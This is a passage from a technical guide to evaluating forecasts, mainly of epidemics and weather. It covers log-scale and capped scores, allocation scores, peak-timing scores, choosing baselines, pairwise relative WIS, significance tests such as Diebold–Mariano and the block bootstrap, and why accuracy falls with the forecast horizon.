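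Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, tested log scoring on seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many modelling teams. The models had forecast cases and deaths in 32 locations between March 2021 and December 2022. When the hub's combined forecast had a median ten times as large for cases two weeks ahead, its weighted interval score (WIS) on the original scale was typically about 7.5 times as large. Average scores therefore mostly reflected large countries and epidemic peaks. Scores were much more even on the log scale.

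For individual forecasts, the models' rankings mostly stayed the same under log scoring. When Bosse and colleagues averaged over places and dates, the rankings changed noticeably, although the combined forecast remained first. One model of case numbers improved because log scoring gave a smaller penalty for its tendency to overshoot. The baseline's relative score worsened because its intervals often reached zero, which made them extremely wide on a log scale.

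Scoring on the log scale penalised forecasts more heavily than scoring on the original scale when they missed the start of a rise from low numbers, as in Germany in July 2021. It penalised them less when they predicted continued growth after a peak, as in May 2022. The log scale suits a user who wants early warning. A hospital manager who paid for hundreds of unnecessary beds may prefer the original scale.

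Log scoring also requires a way to handle zeros, which have no logarithm. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every value before taking logarithms. Adding 0.001 instead gave the smallest locations the most influence on the average, while adding a very large number let large ones dominate again. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself, rather than of the forecasts and observations, makes the score improper. In their simulation, forecasters could improve their scores this way by overstating their certainty.

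### Is the WIS too hard to interpret?

Marshall and colleagues object that the WIS grows with the size of the values being forecast, which makes it hard to compare large states with small ones, or surges with calm periods. A WIS of 50 would be excellent where thousands of people are admitted each week but useless where only 20 are. Dividing by a baseline's WIS gives a relative WIS, but they argue that this is still hard to compare because the baseline is much more accurate in some places and periods than in others. They also consider logarithms hard for non-specialists to interpret.

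Their alternative extends the capped error they used for Maryland hospitals to prediction intervals. It applies the same tolerance and cap to the median's absolute error and to each weighted interval score, then averages the results. In the example with 220 admissions and a tolerance of 150, the median scores 0.80, the 50% interval 0.68 and the 90% interval 0.18, for an average of 0.56. A manager can interpret this average without knowing how many patients the hospital usually admits.

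The cap makes the score improper, as Marshall and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to zero admissions and 30% each to 100 and 200, and the tolerance is 10. The forecaster's true median is 100, which has an expected capped error of 0.7, but reporting zero lowers the expected error to 0.6. Marshall and colleagues therefore recommend the capped score for assessing how useful past forecasts were, and the WIS for competitions and for combining models.

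Defenders of the WIS can also argue that its dependence on scale is often appropriate. Bracher and colleagues want large outbreaks to count for more because they matter more for public health. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on the log scale alongside those on the original scale. Reporting both lets readers compare forecasts across places and still see how large the errors are in numbers of patients. Marshall and colleagues' criticism is strongest when someone must decide whether forecasts were good enough to act on, because neither version of the WIS accounts for how much error the user can tolerate.

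Gerding and colleagues point out that the usual weights in the WIS make it approximate the CRPS and aren't based on any public health decision. They built the allocation score for one such decision, how to divide a limited supply among places. The supply is divided to minimise the unmet need expected under the forecast, which gives every place the same forecast probability of having enough. The score is the unmet need that perfect foresight would have avoided.

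In their example, forecasts for two places split ten units into 2 and 8. The actual needs are 1 and 10, so two units of need go unmet. Perfect foresight would have left one unmet, so the score is the difference, 1. Doubling both forecasts leaves the split and the score unchanged, because only relative need matters when the total supply is fixed.

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of COVID-19 admissions in US states during the Omicron wave, with a hypothetical supply of 15,000 units. For 3 January 2022, the model with the second-best average WIS out of ten had the third-worst allocation score. The model with the best allocation score predicted the states' relative needs better, but ranked only fourth on WIS because its forecasts were generally too low. Over 13 weeks, the two rankings were broadly similar. No individual model allocated supplies better than dividing them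 by population, but the hub's combined forecast did, with an average of 389 units of avoidable unmet need compared with 464 for the division by population. WIS can't be used for this comparison, because a division by population isn't a forecast.

### The date and size of a peak

Influenza forecasters often predict when the season will peak and how high. CDC's *Forecast Targets* explains that these predictions help health authorities allocate staff and resources. Scores for weekly values are poor guides to how well a forecast predicts either quantity. Suppose admissions over seven weeks are 20, 20, 40, 100, 40, 20 and 20, and a forecast predicts a peak of the right size two weeks late. Its RMSE is 44, because it is too low at the real peak and too high at the predicted one. A constant forecast of 37 has an RMSE of 27, even though it predicts no peak.

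The evaluator should therefore compare the predicted and observed peaks directly. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (2026) reports both signed and absolute errors for the timing and size of the peak, alongside the RMSE of the whole curve. Unlike the absolute errors, the signed errors show whether a model consistently predicts the peak too late.

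Forecasters also have to predict the peak's size directly, because it can't be derived from separate weekly intervals. If admissions have a 90% chance of staying below 200 in each of four weeks, the chance that they stay below 200 throughout is 66% if the weeks are independent and up to 90% if they move together. The FluSight Forecast Hub collects forecasts of the peak's size as quantiles, which evaluators can score with the WIS, and forecasts of the peak week as a probability for each week.

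The ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for whole numbers, suits those weekly probabilities because it penalizes near misses less than distant ones. A forecaster who puts all the probability on a single week scores 2 if that week is two weeks too late and 10 if it is ten weeks too late. The logarithmic score is infinitely bad in both cases.

The timing and size of a peak need separate scores because they can become predictable at different times. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026) evaluated forecasts made one month, two weeks and one week before the peak for hospitals in Santiago, Chile. Forecasts of the peak's date were useful at least two weeks ahead, but forecasts of its size became reliable only after the epidemic had accelerated and its growth had begun to slow.

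Forecasts issued after the peak should also be scored separately, because much of the outcome is known by then. *Chimeric Forecasting* (2024) scored influenza forecasts separately before, at and after the peak. From five weeks before the peak, forecasts of its size improved when they combined surveillance data with human judgement, but continued to worsen when they used judgement alone. Averaging the scores over the whole season would have hidden this difference.

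Some periods have no peak. For these, *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, the study of Hong Kong, counted a forecast as correct if it predicted no epidemic. Evaluators need such a rule before the season starts, or they may score forecasts on the date of a meaningless fluctuation.

### Matching the score to the use

The companion score in each row of the table checks for a fault that the main score can miss or conceal.

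| Use of the forecast | Main score | Companion score |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeting for an expected total | RMSE of the mean forecast | Bias |
| Planning for a typical value | MAE of the median forecast, or MASE across different series | Share of outcomes above the forecast, which should be about half |
| Setting a safe upper level | Quantile loss at $\tau = 1 - C/L$ | Share of outcomes below the level, which should be about $\tau$ |
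| Choosing which places come first | Rank correlation across places on each date | Share of cases in the places chosen |
| Dividing a fixed supply among places | Allocation score | Score of a division by population |
| Using a signal that needs conversion | Correlation, after removing a shared season or trend | RMSE of the converted forecasts on later data |
| Making several decisions from one forecast | WIS or CRPS | Coverage, in quiet and busy periods |
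| Detecting growth across places of different size | WIS on the log scale | WIS on the original scale |
| Preparing for the date of a peak | Ranked probability score | Signed error in weeks |
| Preparing for the size of a peak | WIS of the peak forecast | Signed error in patients |

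## Reading several scores together

It helps to check for simple faults first and compare the forecast with others last, because simple faults affect how the other scores should be interpreted. For example, a large bias can explain a large RMSE, but if the bias is zero, the RMSE comes entirely from errors that vary from one forecast to the next.

### An order of reading

1. Plot the forecasts and observations over time. A plot can show a delay, a gap in the data or one enormous miss, all of which an average hides. The Joint Working Group calls this one of the oldest and best methods of verification, but warns that people's judgements of a plot are subjective.
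2. Calculate the bias.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the forecasts by that of the observations. The best ratio equals $r$, so a ratio above 1 always means that the forecasts vary too much.
4. Calculate $r$ within each place, after removing any shared season or trend. Each group needs enough forecasts to give a trustworthy result.
5. Read the MAE and RMSE in the units of the data and compare them with the error the user can tolerate. For probabilistic forecasts, read the WIS and the coverage here too.
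6. Calculate skill against the most accurate simple baseline available.
7. Estimate how uncertain the difference from the baseline, or from a rival model, is.

In the ten-day temperature example, a plot shows that the forecasts were too warm on the coldest day and too cold on the three warmest. The bias is small, at 0.8 °C. The forecasts vary 77% as much as the observations, which is slightly too little given that $r$ is 0.91, and this fits the plot. They typically miss by about 3 °C, with a skill of 0.80 over climatology and 0.74 over persistence. Overall, the forecasts look good, but step 7 gives a less certain answer because ten days is a very short record.

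### Common patterns

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low $r$, low error | Outcomes barely vary, or most of their variation is noise | Error of a constant forecast; highest achievable $r$ | Use the forecasts for the level only, or use the constant |
| High $r$, high error, with bias or wrong amplitude | A systematic fault | Whether the fault was also present in earlier data | Recalibrate on earlier data and test on later data |
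| High $r$, high error, without either fault | Outcomes vary widely | RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the observations | Find a better model or plan for large errors |
| High $r$ overall, low $r$ within places | Differences in size or climate between places | $r$ for each place | Report places separately |
| One model has the better MAE, another the better RMSE | A few large misses, or one model reports medians and the other means | The largest errors; what each forecast represents | Choose the score that matches the use |
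| Good error, poor coverage | Intervals too narrow | Coverage at several levels, in quiet and busy periods | Widen the intervals to match past errors |
| Good skill over one baseline, none over another | A weak baseline | Autocorrelation at the forecast horizon | Use the more accurate baseline |

A forecast with a high correlation can have a large error even without bias or wrong amplitude, and recalibration can't reduce that error. If weekly admissions have a standard deviation of 1,000, even perfectly calibrated forecasts with an $r$ of 0.95 have an RMSE of 312. That may be much smaller than the error of a constant forecast and still be too large for the hospital.

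### Choosing between persistence and climatology

Suppose a series has a constant mean and a constant variance $s_o^2$, and let $\rho$ be its autocorrelation at the forecast horizon. For a forecast two weeks ahead, $\rho$ is the correlation between values two weeks apart. A simple forecast starts from the mean and adds a share $w$ of the latest deviation from it. Its MSE is

$$\text{MSE}(w) = s_o^2\,(1 + w^2 - 2w\rho)$$

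Setting $w = 0$ gives climatology, with an MSE of $s_o^2$. Setting $w = 1$ gives persistence, with an MSE of $2(1 - \rho)s_o^2$, so persistence is more accurate than climatology only when $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. Below that, too much of the latest deviation has faded by the forecast time.

The best weight is $w = \rho$, which gives an MSE of $(1 - \rho^2)s_o^2$. The table shows the RMSE of the three baselines as a share of $s_o$.

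| $\rho$ | Climatology | Persistence | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

A weak baseline can make a weak forecast look useful. A calibrated forecast with an $r$ of 0.3 has an RMSE of $0.954s_o$. When $\rho$ is 0.2, this is 25% lower than the RMSE of persistence, but only 5% lower than that of climatology and 3% lower than that of the best mix. An evaluation against persistence alone could correctly show a 25% reduction in error, although almost all of it would come from not relying too much on the latest value.

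In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Murphy (1992) pointed out that meteorologists had known these results for about 30 years and mostly ignored them. Forecasters generally agreed that the most accurate naive method should be the baseline, yet they used climatology or persistence alone. Murphy expected many published skill scores to fall if forecasters used the mix of the two instead. The effect is largest when $\rho$ is 0.5, where a forecast with an MSE skill of 0.25 over both climatology and persistence has no skill over the mix.

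Forecasters already use mixes of this kind. Barnston (2010) describes a seasonal forecasting system that predicts sea temperatures outside the tropics by adding a shrinking share of last month's anomaly to climatology. The share falls to 37% after three months and 14% after six. Lloyd-Hughes (2004) describes a control forecast for El Niño that combines persistence, climatology and the recent monthly trend. Its developers called it a "no skill" forecast, although it is harder to beat than any of its three parts.

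The formula assumes a stable mean, which a new epidemic doesn't have. An evaluator also has to estimate the mean and $\rho$ from data available before the forecasts began. When the record is short or the series is changing, reporting skill against two or three baselines is safer.

*Mind the Baseline* compared ten types of baseline on data from COVID-19 and influenza forecasting hubs. The share of influenza models that outperformed the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which baseline was used. No baseline met all the criteria for a good reference, and those with well-calibrated intervals were not always accurate.

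A weak baseline is acceptable if it is used only to put errors on a common scale. *EnergyBench* (2026), a live benchmark of day-ahead forecasts for European power markets, divides every model's error by that of a weekly naive forecast. According to the paper, this baseline is weak for wind and solar power, so a relative error well below 1 is expected there and doesn't show that a series is easy to forecast.

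### Relative MAE and relative WIS

Relative MAE is a model's MAE divided by the baseline's MAE on the same forecasts. A value of 0.8 corresponds to a skill of 0.2. Relative WIS is the equivalent ratio for probabilistic forecasts.

The evaluator should average the model's errors and the baseline's errors separately before dividing one by the other. Suppose a model misses by 2 on a calm day and 10 on a difficult one, while the baseline misses by 0.1 and 20. The ratio of the averages is 0.60, so the model made 40% less error. The average of the daily ratios is 10.25, because the baseline was almost exactly right on the calm day, which makes that day's ratio 20. *EnergyBench* uses the ratio of averages for this reason.

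Averaging the ratio of model error to baseline error across several places can also make the ranking of models depend on the baseline. Suppose model A has errors of 1 and 2 in two places, and model B has errors of 2 and 1. If the baseline's errors are 1 and 4, the average ratio is 0.75 for A and 1.13 for B. If the baseline's errors are 4 and 1, the two averages are swapped. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two ratios, is 0.71 for both models with either baseline.

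Comparisons become harder when modelling teams skip weeks or places. A team that forecasts only in quiet weeks gets a low average WIS, because errors are smaller when counts are low. To correct for this, evaluators of epidemic forecasts compare models in pairs, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) calls a "pairwise tournament". For models $m$ and $m'$, let $\theta_{m,m'}$ be the ratio of their mean WIS on the forecasts that both made. With $M$ models, including the baseline,

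$$\theta_m = \left(\prod_{m'=1}^{M}\theta_{m,m'}\right)^{1/M}, \qquad \text{relative WIS}_m = \frac{\theta_m}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The product includes each model's ratio with itself, which is 1. The table gives an example with equal numbers of quiet and epidemic weeks.

| Forecaster | WIS, quiet weeks | WIS, epidemic weeks | Average WIS | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 | 1.00 |
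| Model A | 8 | 60 | 34 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 9 | none submitted | 9 | 0.83 |

Model B has by far the lowest average, but only because it has no forecasts for the epidemic. On shared forecasts, A's WIS is 0.62 times the baseline's and 0.89 times B's, so $\theta_A$ is 0.819. The same calculation gives 1.004 for B and 1.216 for the baseline. Dividing each value by the baseline's 1.216 gives the last column, where A ranks first.

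Model B's relative WIS of 0.83 is better than its direct ratio to the baseline, 0.90, because the method adjusts for how hard the baseline was to beat in the quiet weeks. Model A improved on the baseline by only 20% in those weeks, compared with 40% in the epidemic. But no calculation can show how B would have done in the weeks it skipped.

If every model makes every forecast, relative WIS simplifies to the model's mean WIS divided by the baseline's (*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, 2022). In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used this ratio for combined forecasts of European COVID-19 that covered all the same dates, and compared the forecasts in pairs when they covered different dates.

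Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, applied the pairwise method to 28 models that forecast weekly deaths in US states one to four weeks ahead. To limit the effect of skipped weeks, they included only models with eligible forecasts in at least 60% of the 79 weeks. Their baseline was persistence, with intervals based on past weekly changes. Five of the models show why relative error and coverage should be read together.

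| Model | Relative MAE | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub's combined forecast | 0.66 | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.72 | 0.75 | 52% | 22% |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 0.78 | 0.83 | 91% | 70% |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 0.85 | 1.02 | 34% | 11% |
| DDS-NBDS | 2.19 | 1.25 | 86% | 43% |

USC-SI_kJalpha was one of the most accurate models on both relative scores, yet almost half the outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals. A hospital could have used its central forecasts but not its upper limits. Covid19Sim-Simulator made smaller errors than the baseline, but its intervals were so narrow that its relative WIS was slightly worse. DDS-NBDS had more than twice the baseline's error, although its coverage was better than most models'. UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM covered 91% of outcomes with its 95% intervals, but its 50% intervals were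 too wide, a problem that checking only the 95% intervals would have missed.

Cramer and colleagues also ranked the models on each forecast separately. The hub's combined forecast ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, but it ranked first less often than any other model. Two overconfident models usually ranked near the top or near the bottom, depending on whether the outcome fell close to their forecast. An average score alone would not distinguish them from a consistently mediocre model.

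### Testing whether a difference is real

A confidence interval for $r$ shows how much a short record can establish. The usual method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, transforms $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + r}{1 - r}, \qquad \text{95\% interval for } z:\; z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n - 3}}$$

Transforming the two ends back gives the interval for $r$. With eight independent pairs and an $r$ of zero, it runs from about −0.70 to 0.70. The eight weeks of hospital forecasts with zero correlation are therefore compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. For the ten temperatures, with an $r$ of 0.914, the interval is 0.67 to 0.98. For an $r$ of 0.3, the interval excludes zero only with at least 44 independent pairs.

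Weekly data are rarely independent. If two unrelated series have autocorrelations of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ from one week to the next, and these fade steadily at longer gaps, a common approximation for the effective number of pairs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - \rho_1\rho_2}{1 + \rho_1\rho_2}$$

If the forecasts and observations both have a week-to-week autocorrelation of 0.9, a year of 52 weekly pairs gives about as much information about their correlation as five independent pairs. If the weeks were independent, chance correlations would rarely exceed 0.27, but two unrelated series with this much autocorrelation could have a correlation of 0.8.

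To compare the errors of two forecasts, an evaluator should pair them date by date, because both usually do worse on difficult dates. The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995, works on these paired differences. Let $d_t$ be the baseline's loss on date $t$ minus the model's, where the loss can be the squared error, the absolute error or another score. If $\bar d$ is the average over $n$ dates, the test statistic is

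$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/n}}$$

In large samples, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For independent differences, $\hat\sigma^2$ is their ordinary variance.

On days 2 to 10 of the temperature example, the squared errors of persistence exceed those of the forecasts by 77, 7, −3, 9, 55, 35, 5, 0 and 0. These differences average 20.6, and treating them as independent gives a statistic of 2.16. This passes the large-sample threshold of 1.96 but not the threshold of 2.31 that Student's t-distribution gives for nine values. So the skill of 0.74 over persistence is not quite significant, and two days account for 71% of the forecasts' advantage. With absolute errors, the skill is only 0.46, but the statistic is slightly higher, at 2.26, because those two days have less influence.

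Forecasts several weeks ahead need a different $\hat\sigma^2$. Forecasts for four weeks ahead, issued in consecutive weeks, share three weeks of future events, so one surprise can spoil several of them. Diebold and Mariano therefore added the autocovariances $\hat\gamma_l$, the covariances between differences $l$ weeks apart. For a horizon of $h$ weeks,

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{l=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_l$$

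If the differences have autocorrelations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three weeks, this variance is four times the ordinary one, so the standard error doubles and a statistic of 3 falls to 1.5.

In small samples the estimate $\hat\sigma^2$ is unreliable and can be negative, as Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found for forecasts several steps ahead. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, allow for this uncertainty by using a stricter threshold, which keeps the rate of false positives close to the intended 5%. In one version the threshold comes from a t-distribution and can be 2.45 instead of 1.96.

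In *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, Coroneo, Iacone and Paccagnini (2023) applied this approach to forecasts of US deaths. According to their summary on VoxEU, they compared forecasts from eight teams and two combined forecasts with a quadratic curve fitted to the latest five observations. No team outperformed the curve one week ahead, although some did at three and four weeks. A test on a short record can easily miss a real difference, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the forecasts are equally accurate.

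Strong dependence causes a more serious problem. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2025) compares a simple model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%. Inflation can stay far from 2% for long periods, so the constant's errors persist, and so do the differences in loss. The test failed to find a significant difference even at short horizons, where the constant was less accurate. It can therefore be harder to show that a good model beats a poor baseline than to show that it beats a nearly equal rival. With even stronger dependence, the test starts to find significant differences between equally accurate forecasts. Coroneo and Iacone suggest first testing whether the differences in loss wander without returning to a stable mean.

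A block bootstrap is an alternative that also works for correlations, skill scores and relative WIS. The evaluator divides the record into blocks of consecutive dates and draws blocks at random, with replacement, until the new record is as long as the original. Each block keeps both models' forecasts for every place, because an unexpected wave can affect many places at once. The evaluator then recalculates the difference in scores, and repeats the resampling a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

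The blocks must be longer than the typical run of related errors, which limits what we can learn from a short record. A year of weekly forecasts contains only six full eight-week blocks, however many states it covers. If the year had only one epidemic, even a careful bootstrap can't show how the models would compare in the next one.

Testing many models creates false positives too. If 20 models are exactly as accurate as the baseline, about one will differ from it significantly at the 5% level by chance.

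### A case where the protocol changed the ranking

Studies have disagreed about how well AI weather models forecast extremes. Olivetti and Messori found in 2024 that AI models were marginally better than physics-based models for the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that physics-based models were better at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether the choice of score could explain the disagreement.

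Biegert and colleagues compared three AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. All four made forecasts from the same 708 starting times in 2022, for one to ten days ahead, on the same grid. A record was a value beyond anything observed at that grid point in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The main results cover all land except Antarctica. They kept these choices fixed and changed only the score.

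On occasions when a record occurred, HRES generally had the lowest squared error at every lead time. Squared error calculated only on these occasions excludes false alarms, so a model can lower it by predicting extremes too often. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

The second score, threshold-weighted squared error, also penalizes false alarms. HRES did much worse on it than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. This score is not neutral either. If the record is 40 °C, forecasting 39 °C when 41 °C occurs gives a penalty of 1, while forecasting 41 °C when 39 °C occurs gives a penalty of 3. Ordinary squared error would be 4 in both cases.

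The results for heat records show why the ranking changed.

| Model | Records missed | False alarms among forecast records | Forecast records ÷ observed records | Share of threshold-weighted error from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 86% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 31% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 59% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 19% |

HRES forecast too many heat records, while the AI models forecast too few. Training explains much of this difference, because AI weather models typically learn to minimise squared or absolute error, which rewards forecasts near the mean or median. HRES instead produces one possible version of the coming weather.

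A third score measures how well each model's forecasts predict extremes after recalibration. Neither type of model was consistently better on this score. Biegert and colleagues also separated the threshold-weighted error into miscalibration and discrimination. Discrimination was similar for all four models, although Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. The models' forecasts therefore contained roughly the same information about coming extremes and differed mainly in how often they predicted one. A warning service that considers misses worse than false alarms could probably use Aurora with a lower threshold for issuing warnings, after testing that threshold on earlier data.

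The results also depended on the region. When Biegert and colleagues included the oceans and Antarctica, HRES went from forecasting 1.52 times as many heat records as occurred to forecasting 0.36 times as many. Aurora then beat HRES on heat records even by the score that ignores false alarms. The study's 99% confidence intervals treat errors at different places and times as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The weather data used as the truth are also closely connected to HRES, which may slightly favour HRES.

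The same dilemma arises when evaluating epidemic forecasts at turning points. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only the weeks when a trend changed could reward models that regularly predict dramatic changes that don't happen. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model predicts surges should therefore also count its false alarms.

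## Why accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens

Forecasts get worse further ahead mainly because unforeseeable events accumulate between the last data and the target date, and small errors in the starting point have more time to grow. How fast accuracy falls, and whether it levels off, depends on the kind of series. Several simple kinds have exact formulas for this decline, and most real series combine more than one kind.

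### Series that return to their average

In a first-order autoregressive process, each value keeps a fixed share $\phi$ of the previous deviation from the mean and adds a random shock:

$$x_{t+1} = \phi x_t + e_{t+1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the deviation from the mean in week $t$, $\phi$ is between 0 and 1, and the shocks $e$ are independent with a mean of zero. Applying the rule $h$ times gives

$$x_{t+h} = \phi^h x_t + \left(e_{t+h} + \phi e_{t+h-1} + \dots + \phi^{h-1} e_{t+1}\right)$$

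At the origin the forecaster knows $x_t$ but none of the shocks in the brackets. The best forecast is therefore $\phi^h x_t$, and the bracket is its error. Each extra week shrinks the known part and adds another shock to the error. This forecast is the best mix of persistence and climatology described earlier, with $\rho = \phi^h$, so its correlation and RMSE are

$$r = \phi^h, \qquad \frac{\text{RMSE}}{s_o} = \sqrt{1 - \phi^{2h}}$$

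The table uses $\phi = 0.9$.

| Weeks ahead | $r$ | RMSE ÷ $s_o$, best forecast | RMSE ÷ $s_o$, persistence | Reduction in RMSE over persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 18% |

The error grows fastest at the start and then flattens as it approaches $s_o$, the error of climatology. The forecast's percentage reduction in RMSE relative to persistence, $1 - \sqrt{(1 + \phi^h)/2}$, keeps growing, and approaches 29% as the forecast becomes no better than climatology. A modelling team can therefore correctly report that its model beats persistence by more at ten weeks than at one, even though the model is much less accurate at ten weeks. This happens because persistence gets worse faster, and from week seven it is worse than climatology. Relative to climatology, the best forecast's reduction in RMSE falls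 from 56% at one week to 6% at ten.

The best forecasts also vary less at longer horizons. Their standard deviation is $\phi^h s_o$, so at ten weeks they vary about a third as much as the outcomes. Forecasts that vary more than that have the conditional bias that Murphy and Epstein found in weather forecasts beyond about four days.

Pohle separated miscalibration in economic forecasts from weaker discrimination, meaning lost information. Average forecasts of US inflation and growth by a panel of professional forecasters were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. They showed no sign of miscalibration, so the loss of accuracy came from weaker discrimination. In the Bank of England's forecasts, discrimination declined gradually towards zero at most of the quantiles Pohle examined, and miscalibration often rose after that. Recalibration could help reduce this miscalibration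 but could not restore the lost discrimination.

### Random walks

If $\phi$ is 1, the shocks never fade and the series is a random walk. It has no average to return to, so persistence is the best forecast. After $h$ weeks the error is the sum of $h$ independent shocks. If each has a standard deviation of $s_e$, then

$$\text{RMSE} = s_e\sqrt{h}$$

The error grows with the horizon and never levels off. At four weeks it is twice the one-week error, and at 16 weeks it is four times the one-week error.

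Correlation can hide this growth. Suppose ten years of weekly data from a random walk have a standard deviation of nine times $s_e$. Between horizons of four and 16 weeks, the typical error of a persistence forecast doubles, but its correlation with the outcomes falls only from about 0.98 to 0.90. The correlation stays high because the series has wandered so far over the decade that the latest value is still fairly close to the outcome by comparison.

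An analyst can't tell from short horizons alone whether the error will level off. With $\phi = 0.99$, the error at four weeks is 1.97 times the error at one week, almost the same ratio as for a random walk. At 100 weeks it is 6.6 times the one-week error, compared with 10 times for a random walk. Extrapolating from the first few weeks could badly misjudge the error a year or two ahead.

### Epidemic growth

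When cases grow exponentially at a constant rate, the log error is the error in the weekly growth rate multiplied by the number of weeks, as in the earlier example of log scoring. If the forecaster's estimate of the rate has a standard deviation of $s_g$, the log error after $h$ weeks has a standard deviation of $s_g h$. This standard deviation grows in proportion to the horizon, faster than that of a random walk, which grows with the square root of the horizon.

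A value of 0.1 for $s_g$ is realistic, because Poisson noise alone produces that much uncertainty when growth is estimated from two weekly counts of about 200. The 95% range then runs from the central forecast divided by $e^{1.96 \times 0.1h}$ to the central forecast multiplied by the same factor, which is 1.2 at one week and 2.2 at four. If the central forecast for four weeks ahead is 1,000 admissions, the range is roughly 460 to 2,190.

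Growth rates also change as people alter their behaviour, gain immunity or respond to the weather. Suppose the rate follows a random walk with weekly steps of standard deviation $s_d$. A change in the first week affects growth in all $h$ weeks, a change in the second week affects $h - 1$ of them, and so on. Adding these effects gives

$$\text{SD of log error from drift} = s_d\sqrt{\frac{h(h+1)(2h+1)}{6}} \approx \frac{s_d\,h^{1.5}}{\sqrt{3}}$$

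The approximation is close at long horizons. The table compares the 95% factors for a constant rate with those for a drifting one, using $s_g = 0.1$ in both cases and $s_d = 0.05$ for the drift.

| Weeks ahead | Constant rate | Drifting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 8.2 |

The two are indistinguishable at one week, so a model that ignores drift can have well-calibrated intervals at short range but far too narrow ones at eight weeks. The formula eventually fails in real epidemics because susceptible people run out, which limits how far cases can rise.

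### Seasonal series

A season gives the forecaster information that doesn't expire. Suppose 60% of a series' variance is a seasonal wave that the forecaster knows exactly, and the other 40% is an autoregressive process with $\phi = 0.8$. The best forecast adds the shrinking deviation to the seasonal value, and its correlation with the outcome is

$$r = \sqrt{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8^{2h}}$$

| Weeks ahead | $r$ | Anomaly correlation | RMSE ÷ $s_o$, best forecast | RMSE ÷ $s_o$, persistence |
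|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| 26 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| 52 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The raw correlation levels off at 0.77, while the anomaly correlation falls to zero. Half a year ahead, the forecast gives only the usual seasonal pattern. A hospital can still use it to set a winter budget, but it won't help anyone judge whether this winter will be worse than usual.

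The error of a persistence forecast is largest at 26 weeks, when it uses a summer value to forecast winter, and halves by week 52, when the season is the same again. Skill over persistence therefore peaks at 26 weeks for a reason unrelated to the quality of the forecast being evaluated. A persistence baseline that carries forward the latest anomaly instead of the latest value avoids the problem.

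### Chaos

Forecasts can also fail without any random shocks. In a chaotic system, fixed rules determine every future value, but almost identical starting points soon lead to different outcomes. A standard example, which May, in *Necessity and Chance*, a 1994 lecture by a mathematical biologist, uses to explain the idea, is the equation

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t)$$

Suppose the true value is 0.300 and the forecaster, who knows the equation, measures it as 0.301.

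| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.300 | 0.538 | 0.022 | 0.321 | 0.448 | 0.043 |
| Forecast | 0.301 | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.258 | 0.719 | 0.620 |
| Error | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.063 | 0.271 | 0.577 |

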